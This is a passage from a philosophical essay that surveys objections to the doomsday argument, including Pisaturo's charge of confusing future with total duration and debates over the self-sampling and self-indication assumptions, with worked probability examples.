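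Leslie's method would have produced a much higher figure. If someone assigned a probability of 3% to a total of 80 billion and 97% to a total of 80 trillion, the factor of 1,000 would raise the 3% to about 97%. The result is only 25% when the prior covers all the totals in between, because many of the alternatives to early extinction are not much larger than 80 billion. The gap between Leslie's hypotheses comes from his view that humanity will either die out on Earth or spread through the galaxy. Someone with no idea when either would happen would not expect a gap just above 80 billion.

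SSA still makes a large difference in this example. Once the smaller totals are ruled out, the probability of a total above 10 trillion is 47% without SSA and 0.6% with it. Using totals consistently removes the near-certainty of extinction within 150 years but leaves a strong shift against a very long future, so the charge of confusing durations does not refute SSA by itself.

The doomsday argument also produces a shift when the prior is flat. Two of its critics, Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver, treated every total number of humans up to 2,048 billion as equally likely. Bostrom replied that even on this prior, the argument lowers the expected population from 994 billion to 562 billion for someone who is the 60-billionth human, a fall of over 43%. But 994 billion is the expected number of people still to come, while 562 billion is an expected total. The expected total before the shift is 1,054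 billion, so the fall is 47%. Bostrom made the kind of mistake that Pisaturo complains about, although correcting it slightly strengthens his case.

### What ordinary estimates already include

Dieks (2001) had by then found a different fault with the prior. *The Probability of Doom* calls the doomsday argument formally valid but ineffective, because it determines only the relation between the prior and the posterior, not what either should be. In the example with totals of 80 billion and 80 trillion, SSA requires that learning one's rank multiply the odds of the smaller total by 1,000. Someone can meet this requirement by starting at even odds and ending at 1,000 to 1, or by starting at 1 to 1,000 and ending at even odds.

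The dispute is about whether an ordinary estimate of the risk belongs at the start of the calculation or at the end. Dieks (2005) argues in *Reasoning About the Future* that it belongs at the end, because it already reflects our place in history. We can use scientific probabilities to predict an event because we know that we live a certain time before it might happen. A patient who wakes from a coma without knowing the century cannot use a forecast for the years up to 2150, since the danger may have passed long ago.

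Dieks concludes that forgetting the date should drastically change our degrees of belief, and that learning it again should change them back. If the ordinary estimate is 50% for each total, someone who forgets the date should give the smaller total only about 0.1%, then return to 50% on learning the date. SIA yields the same numbers, but Dieks says he doesn't need to assume it.

Dieks applies the same analysis to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. After heads, they wake her only on Monday. After tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. "Thirders" think that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/3, which rises to 1/2 if she learns that it is Monday. "Halfers" think that she should say 1/2 on waking and, by Bayes's theorem, 2/3 if she learns that it is Monday. Heads corresponds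 to a short human history and Monday to an early birth rank. Dieks concludes that thirders should find the doomsday argument ineffective and halfers should accept that doom is imminent, but he thinks the halfers are wrong.

Pisaturo acknowledges some similarity between his argument and Dieks's 2007 version, but says that his does not rely on SSA. Dieks can accept the factor of 1,000 and still deny that it should raise our estimate of the risk. Pisaturo rejects the factor as well.

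I find Dieks's point about forecasts persuasive, since nobody estimates the danger of nuclear war without knowing that nuclear weapons exist now.

Defenders of SSA can agree that such an estimate uses the date but deny that it accounts for how early that date would be in a very long history. Bostrom says that if the doomsday argument is sound, people have systematically underestimated the risk by overlooking this.

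### A shift whatever the evidence

Ben O'Neill raises a more general objection in "Assessing the 'Bayesian Shift' in the Doomsday Argument" (The Journal of Philosophy, 2014). He argues that the rules of probability do not allow evidence to shift a belief in the same direction whatever it turns out to be. Before one looks at the evidence, the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the prior. If every possible observation would raise a probability, one should have raised it already. Greenberg's review similarly argues that drawing a numbered ball from an urn can be evidence that the urn holds few balls only if drawing some other ball would have been evidence that it holds many.

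Leslie's calculation breaks this rule if the hypotheses concern the future. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 5% to 20 billion more births and 95% to about 80 trillion more, and keeps those probabilities whatever their birth rank turns out to be. Adding their birth rank to each number of future births gives the two totals, and SSA then determines the factor.

| Birth rank | Total if the future is short | Total if the future is long | Factor in favor of short | Probability of a short future |
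|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 21 billion | 79.94 trillion | 3,807 | 99.5% |
| 60 billion | 80 billion | 80 trillion | 1,000 | 98% |
| 1 trillion | 1.02 trillion | 80.94 trillion | 79 | 81% |
| 10 trillion | 10.02 trillion | 89.94 trillion | 9 | 32% |

The probability stays above 5% however high the rank is. This person knows in advance that learning the rank will make extinction seem nearer, so the initial 5% cannot have been right.

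With fixed totals the problem disappears. Let totals of 80 billion and 80 trillion be equally likely. Under SSA, the probability of having a rank among the first 80 billion is 1 if the total is small and 1/1,000 if it is large, or 50.05% overall. Someone who finds that they have such a rank raises the probability of the smaller total to 99.9%. Someone with a higher rank, which has a probability of 49.95%, lowers it to zero. The average is

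$0.5005 \times 0.999 + 0.4995 \times 0 = 0.5$

which equals the prior. O'Neill's rule therefore excludes the doomsday argument when its hypotheses move with the observer, but not when the totals are fixed.

### Fixing the total first

Defenders of the argument usually assign probabilities to the totals before anyone learns their rank. *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* does this with a coin toss that decides how many people will be in a row of numbered cubicles, much like the numbered rooms in Olum's example. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* follows the same order in the standard human version, where a person first learns only that they belong to the population, gives each total a probability of 50%, and then learns that their rank is early.

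Although no coin toss decides humanity's size, a defender can describe the dangers by birth number instead of by date. Suppose an outside observer knows that a species will invent nuclear weapons shortly before its 60-billionth birth. The observer gives it a 5% chance of ending at 80 billion births, and otherwise expects it to colonize its galaxy and reach 80 trillion. These are probabilities of totals, and a member of the species could know them without knowing their own rank. When the member learns that their rank is early, SSA raises the 5% probability to 98% without confusing the future with the total.

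In 2011, a LessWrong reader, Manfred, asked Pisaturo for something similar. Pisaturo had used an example in which a species builds a defense against asteroids, and Manfred wanted him to vary the present while holding the date of the defense fixed. Pisaturo replied that he holds the present fixed and varies the length of the past. People normally think about risk this way, but they can convert their estimates into birth numbers because they know how many births there have been. Pisaturo's charge therefore succeeds against the way Leslie arrived at his prior, but the same prior can be justified in another way.

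Dieks's objection still applies to the translated version, and it is easiest to see when the risk is well known. Northcott, in *A Dilemma for the Doomsday Argument*, imagines that astronomers discover an asteroid that will reach Earth within days and has a 50% chance of hitting it and killing everyone. The doomsday argument contradicts the astronomers if it changes that figure and is irrelevant if it doesn't. Northcott thinks that it would lower the figure, because he treats the argument as a separate estimate on which humanity is unlikely to end within days. Leslie's method would raise the figure to more than 99.9%, given a 50% chance that 60 billion people will ever live and a 50% chance that 80 trillion will.

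Northcott then replaces the asteroid with a single quantum event that has a 50% chance of destroying Earth. Anyone who changes this figure because of their birth rank must disagree with a law of physics. Leslie allows that the doomsday argument is weaker if the universe is indeterministic, which may be why his own revision from 5% to 40% multiplied the odds by only about 13. But he still expects some shift, so he too would have to disagree with the physicists, though by less.

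## Can the self-sampling assumption be saved? Objections and replies, 2011 to 2026

Stating the prior in birth numbers answers Pisaturo's charge about durations, but the doomsday argument still needs SSA, under which a person is equally likely to have any place in the birth order. Pisaturo attacks SSA directly in *The Longevity Argument*, an e-book published in 2011. He claims that people who use SSA to predict extinction also hold beliefs about the dangers that contradict SSA. He outlined the objection on LessWrong on August 14, 2011, in *The Doomsday Argument and Self-Sampling Assumption are wrong*.

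### The asteroid model

Pisaturo imagines a species on another planet whose only serious danger is an asteroid strike, which has the same probability $q$ every year. The species is living through a window of $N$ years without a strike. How likely is the present to be year $Y$ of that window? There must have been a strike, then $Y$ safe years up to now, then $N-Y$ more safe years, then another strike. The probability of all this is

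$q(1-q)^Y(1-q)^{N-Y}q = q^2(1-q)^N$

The probability no longer depends on $Y$, so the present is equally likely to be any year of the window. This is what SSA implies, with years in place of births.

Even here, learning $Y$ gives no reason to expect the next strike sooner. A window of $N$ years contains $N$ years that could be the present, so the model makes long windows more probable in proportion to their length, which cancels the factor of $1/N$. The same cancellation occurs with Caves's storms.

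Now suppose that the species has just finished a defense against asteroids, which cuts the yearly risk from $q$ to a much smaller $r$. The probability becomes proportional to $q(1-q)^Y(1-r)^{N-Y}r$, which depends on $Y$ as

$\left(\frac{1-q}{1-r}\right)^Y$

Pisaturo states this only in symbols, but it can be illustrated with $q$ at 1%, $r$ at 0.01% and a window of 10,000 years. Each extra year in the past then makes the arrangement about 1% less probable. The expected position of the present is about year 100, rather than year 5,000, and there is a 99% chance that it falls within the first 500 years. The present probably falls early because long survival is much less likely under the old risk than under the new one.

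Leslie's prior contains a drop of this kind, when people start spreading through the galaxy. To match it, Pisaturo extends the model to a defense still 150 years away. Suppose the risks are the same as before and the present is year 100 of the window. Under SSA, that position is 50 times as probable if the total is 200 years as it is if the total is 10,000. In Pisaturo's extended model, it is less than twice as probable.

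He concludes that the pattern of risk determines the reference class, so he counts in whichever unit has a constant risk. If the risk is constant neither per year nor per birth, SSA applies to neither unit. In his view, Leslie and Bostrom never solved the reference class problem because they missed its dependence on the pattern of risk.

This can't be right as a general rule. Someone who turns on a television at a random moment during a two-hour film is equally likely to be in any minute of it, even though the film can't end before its last minute. Pisaturo states the rule only for processes like his asteroid strikes, but it can fail for them too.

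### Manfred's objection

Manfred, the LessWrong reader who asked for a different version of the model, noticed that $Y$ represents both the present year and the year in which the species builds its defense, so changing $Y$ changes both. Manfred thought the equations showed only that a species is more likely to survive for $N$ years if it builds its safety systems early. In *The Doomsday Argument and Self-Sampling Assumption are wrong*, Pisaturo defended holding the present fixed, so that $Y$ measures only how long ago the last strike happened.

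Neither of them worked out Manfred's version, but it is short. Let the defense come $D$ years after the last strike, wherever the present may be. A window of $N$ years then has probability

$q(1-q)^D(1-r)^{N-D}r$

and $Y$ doesn't appear. The risk still drops abruptly, but this no longer makes any year more likely than another to be the present. If nothing else reveals the date, SSA's even spread is available again.

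So each is right about their own calculation. People who know that the defense has just been put in place should not treat the present as a random year, while people who know the outline of the species' history but not their own place in it may do so. Defenders of the doomsday argument want us to reason like the second group.

Pisaturo's best reply is in a passage from the e-book that he quotes in the post. The information that the risk was high in the past and will be low in the future is true only of the present, and he says that it "cannot be removed without consequence", because the prior probabilities depend on it. Dieks says something similar about the patient who wakes from a coma. The reply works against Leslie, whose 5% came from someone who knew the date, but it should not work against a prior that does not depend on the date.

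### The unmeasured digit

Schwarz's 2024 blog post *Reasoning about doom* describes such a prior. Schwarz teaches the doomsday argument to philosophy students and finds that flaws in the usual version distract them from the interesting question. One flaw is that it allows only two totals. If every total from 1 to $10^{100}$ is equally likely at first, then under SSA a total of exactly 100 billion ends up about as probable as a total within 500 of 100 trillion. Someone with a birth rank of 50 billion would then have a 99.7% chance of being in the first half of humanity, which is not an alarming conclusion. The usual version also ignores nearly everything we know. If a population of bacteria has doubled every hour for days, we expect it to keep growing for a while, whatever we think about random samples.

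Schwarz's replacement, "Doom II", avoids both flaws. In it, we have built a device that will either kill everyone or ensure that humanity survives among the planets for millions of years. It will kill everyone if a certain digit of a physical constant is even, and nobody has been able to measure that digit. It seems reasonable to give each outcome a probability of 1/2. But SSA, combined with our early birth rank, makes the digit almost certainly even, with a probability of 99.9% on Leslie's totals.

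A commenter on Schwarz's blog thought the case was too specific, because the doomsday argument is meant for many small dangers that vary over time, not a single device that suddenly raises the risk to 50%. But SSA makes no exception for sudden dangers.

The charge of confusing durations doesn't apply to Doom II. The prior concerns the future, but the digit has the same value whenever one asks about it, and anyone who knows at which birth the device appears can work out the total number of births for an odd digit and for an even one. Pisaturo therefore has to rely entirely on his objection to SSA. That objection succeeds for people who know that they live when the device is about to operate. The number of births before the device is the same whether the digit is odd or even, so learning that number gives them no evidence about the digit.

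A defender of SSA will ask these people to set that knowledge aside too, and to consider the digit as if they might live long before or long after the device. Pisaturo can't reply that the probability of 1/2 depends on knowing the date, because it comes from ignorance of physics. He would have to say that someone who doesn't know the date should not give the even digit a probability of 1/2, because if the digit is odd, there are many more people who might be in that position. That sounds a lot like SIA, which he also rejects.

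### Is SIA the only way out?

Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, argues that everyone who rejects SIA must accept the doomsday argument and some stranger conclusions. One comes from a story of Bostrom's in which Adam and Eve, the only people so far, resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. They know that a child would lead to billions of descendants. Without the deer, they would be the first two people out of billions, which is extremely improbable under SSA, so Adam can expect a deer to appear.

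Bostrom accepted this conclusion. He pointed out that sound probabilistic reasoning will mislead some people in unusual positions, and Adam's position is very unusual. Adelstein replies that the problem is that Adam has no good reason to expect the deer, not that he will turn out to be wrong. A plainer example is a bomb that destroys the world only if a random number between 1 and 50 comes up 47. The chance of that is 2%, but SSA raises it to 95% with Leslie's totals.

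To show that only SIA avoids such results, Adelstein imagines an Adam who doesn't know who he is. Adam thinks it equally likely that the first human has no descendants and that the first human has enough to bring the total to 10 billion. Then a voice tells him that he is the first human. He was certain to be the first human if there are no descendants and very unlikely to be otherwise, so he becomes confident that he will have none. Suppose God now says that there will be billions of descendants unless 20 coins all land heads. If Adam gave 20 heads the usual chance of about one in a million before he knew who he was, he should now be 99.99% sure of it. He can avoid this only if he strongly favored the larger population before he heard the voice. Adelstein says that favoring a larger population because one exists is SIA.

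The philosopher David Builes has defended another response, starting at even odds and keeping them on learning that one is early. Adelstein compares this to "heads I win, tails we're even". If the possible totals are 80 billion and 80 trillion, a person following this policy would still give the larger total a 50% chance after finding an early rank, but would become certain of it after finding a late one. The starting probability should equal the average of these two results, which is 75%, so 50% was wrong. O'Neill used the same rule against the doomsday argument.

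One could also leave future people out of the reference class. *The Meta-Anthropic Argument*, a recent LessWrong post, says that one may treat oneself as typical of everyone who has lived so far but not of everyone who ever will, since that would require knowledge of future events. But SSA doesn't require such knowledge, because one only supposes a total, works out how probable one's birth rank would be given that total, and repeats this for the other possible totals. Adelstein finds the restriction parochial, and it doesn't help an Adam who can't tell which people are in the future.

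Pisaturo avoids the absurd forecast, because he would judge the coins from the present and give 20 heads a probability of one in a million. But if Adam thought he was equally likely to be any of the people before he heard the voice, he can reach that answer only if he had first given 20 heads a probability of about one in $10^{16}$. If he thought the chances were unequal, the number changes, but he must still have leaned towards the larger population unless he was already certain of being first. Pisaturo can say that a person so ignorant has no usable probabilities, or he can accept that Adam leaned this way and explain it as Dieks does. He can't reject both SSA and SIA and also let the ignorant Adam start with the ordinary odds.

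Adelstein's title still overstates the result. The argument forces a preference for larger populations when a known chance will decide the future, but SIA favors them in other cases too. Adelstein accepts that if enough royal flushes in a poker game a hundred years ago would have made the universe infinite, we should believe that they came up. Adelstein also accepts that SIA favors theories on which every possible person exists. Someone could accept the coins' known chances without accepting either of these conclusions, but they would need a reason for treating the cases differently.

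SSA can also lead to presumptuous conclusions about the past. Suppose archaeologists find good evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric people lived before us. Under SSA, our late arrival would be very surprising, so Adelstein imagines a philosopher telling the archaeologists that their data must be wrong.

### Two asteroids

Northcott raises a similar objection to SSA that doesn't rely on Adam or a voice from heaven. His example has an asteroid heading for Earth. Suppose a second is heading for Mars, and astronomers give each a 50% chance of hitting. The doomsday argument changes the probability for Earth but not for Mars, although the physical evidence is the same for both.

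A defender might reply that the doomsday argument only supplies a starting probability, which the astronomers' observations then override. Northcott says this makes the argument irrelevant. To show how the two might combine, he treats them as separate estimates and weights them by their precision. If the astronomers' estimate is 50%, the doomsday estimate is 0.1%, and both are equally precise, the result is about 25%. If the doomsday estimate has a standard deviation a hundred times that of the astronomers' estimate, the result is 49.995%. This is an odd way to represent SSA, which multiplies the odds by a factor and doesn't produce an estimate with a margin of error, but the example of the two asteroids doesn't depend on it.

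Northcott leaves the doomsday argument one possible role, which is to set our probabilities before we consider any evidence. Some of the argument's influence might then survive where the evidence is imprecise. He suspects that what we have since learned about evolution, volcanoes and asteroids has swamped that influence, but he admits that this is hard to prove. It is also doubtful, because other evidence, however plentiful, can offset a factor of 1,000 only if it favors a long future by a comparable amount.

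### Mogensen's "crucial flaw"

In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen (2019) also says that the Carter–Leslie argument has a crucial flaw, but a different one from the flaw Pisaturo found. Mogensen even uses the kind of prior that Pisaturo criticizes, assigning 5% to a total of 100 billion people, which represents humanity failing to survive the present dangerous period, and 95% to a total of 100 trillion.

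The flaw Mogensen has in mind is counting the same evidence twice. SIA first multiplies the odds of the larger total by 1,000. I then notice that I am here now, in a place and time that exactly one person occupies whichever total is right. Under SSA, I am 1,000 times as likely to be that person if the total is small, which cancels the effect of SIA. My exact birth rank does not add another factor of 1,000. If somebody occupies my place on either hypothesis, I must have been born before all the people who will exist only if the total is large, and once I know that, my exact rank is no further evidence about which total is right.

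This argument doesn't help Pisaturo, because its first step needs SIA. Without SIA, nothing offsets the shift that comes from being here now, so extinction already looks near before anyone considers their birth rank. Still, both of them think that people who consider the doomsday argument already know something about their place in history that makes their birth rank redundant.

*Doomsday rings twice* then offers a new argument for early extinction, based on importance instead of rank. If we live in a uniquely dangerous period, we are among the most important people who will ever live, because we can affect whether humanity survives it. Mogensen supposes that there are 10 billion such people. A randomly chosen person is 1,000 times as likely to be one of them if the total number of people is 100 billion than if it is 100 trillion, so the probability of early extinction rises from 5% to 98%.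 Pisaturo thought that the drop in risk after such a period contradicted SSA, but Mogensen uses it as evidence and applies SSA to it.

Mogensen thinks that the new argument avoids the flaw in the old one, because being here now doesn't reveal how important one is. The new argument doesn't seem to avoid it, though, because anyone who knows that they are among the first 100 billion people has a one-in-ten chance of being among the 10 billion important ones, whichever total is right. Learning that one is important therefore adds no more than learning one's exact rank does. Mogensen resists the conclusion by becoming much less confident that we can affect the long-run future.

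### Reception

Pisaturo's objections have had little influence on this debate. The publisher's page for *Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future* listed five citations in July 2024, fifteen years after the paper came out. Gott, Leslie and Bostrom do not seem to have replied to it in print.

Recent discussions concentrate on other objections. Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?*, by the mathematics writer Jack Murtagh, describes four, none of which is the confusion of future with total duration. Two are the choice of reference class and SIA. The others are that a caveman using the argument would have badly underestimated humanity's future, and that a birth rank can't cause the end of the world.

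*The Doomsday Argument is Reasonable and Mostly Points to Longevity*, a LessWrong post whose forecasts start from 2025, calls the self-indication assumption the "standard trick" for getting rid of the argument. The post accepts the argument and presents its conclusion as fairly cheerful, since it gives humanity an even chance of lasting until 2919. A commenter who counted only people who think about such arguments, starting in 1970, got 2082 instead.

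Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) also focus mainly on the reference class in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, which defends the doomsday shift. They start from everything a reasoner, Alice, knows about herself, including her birth rank. The evidence is that someone with exactly these memories exists and that Alice is that person. Only one place in the birth order fits her description, so a larger humanity does not make her existence more likely. The probability that she is selected is still $1/N$.

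Radford Neal, a statistician, proposed in 2006 to use only the fact that such a person exists, which removes the shift. Brewer and colleagues reject this because it would let Alice draw a strong conclusion about life elsewhere from her own existence. If her prior spreads the chance of life arising on a habitable planet evenly over many orders of magnitude, she could conclude with 99.9% confidence that this chance is above one in a thousand.

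They accept the strange results that the last person alive after a catastrophe should infer that relatively few people had lived before, and that someone born in Monaco who knew nothing else about the sizes of countries could be 75% confident that it had more people than the United States. They answer, much as Bostrom did, that any statistical method misleads people who get unusual data. Adelstein's reply to Bostrom also applies here, since their factor of $1/N$ would make the digit in Doom II almost certainly even.

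Brewer and colleagues argue that the reference class problem is only apparent. Alice's chance of being a particular member of the genus *Homo* equals the fraction of the genus that is *Homo sapiens* multiplied by her chance of being a particular *Homo sapiens*. Each class therefore yields a conclusion about its own size, and the conclusions are consistent, provided that the class is large enough for the question.

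This works as long as the fraction is unknown and independent of the size of the class, but it can fail when we know more. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 trillion members of other *Homo* species lived before us, and that *Homo sapiens* will number either 80 billion or 80 trillion. Sampling from our own species favors the smaller total by a factor of 1,000. Sampling from the genus favors it by a factor of only 9, because the genus has about 10 trillion members in one case and 90 trillion in the other. Two people who agreed on every fact about the past would then disagree about extinction if one sampled from the species and the other from the genus.
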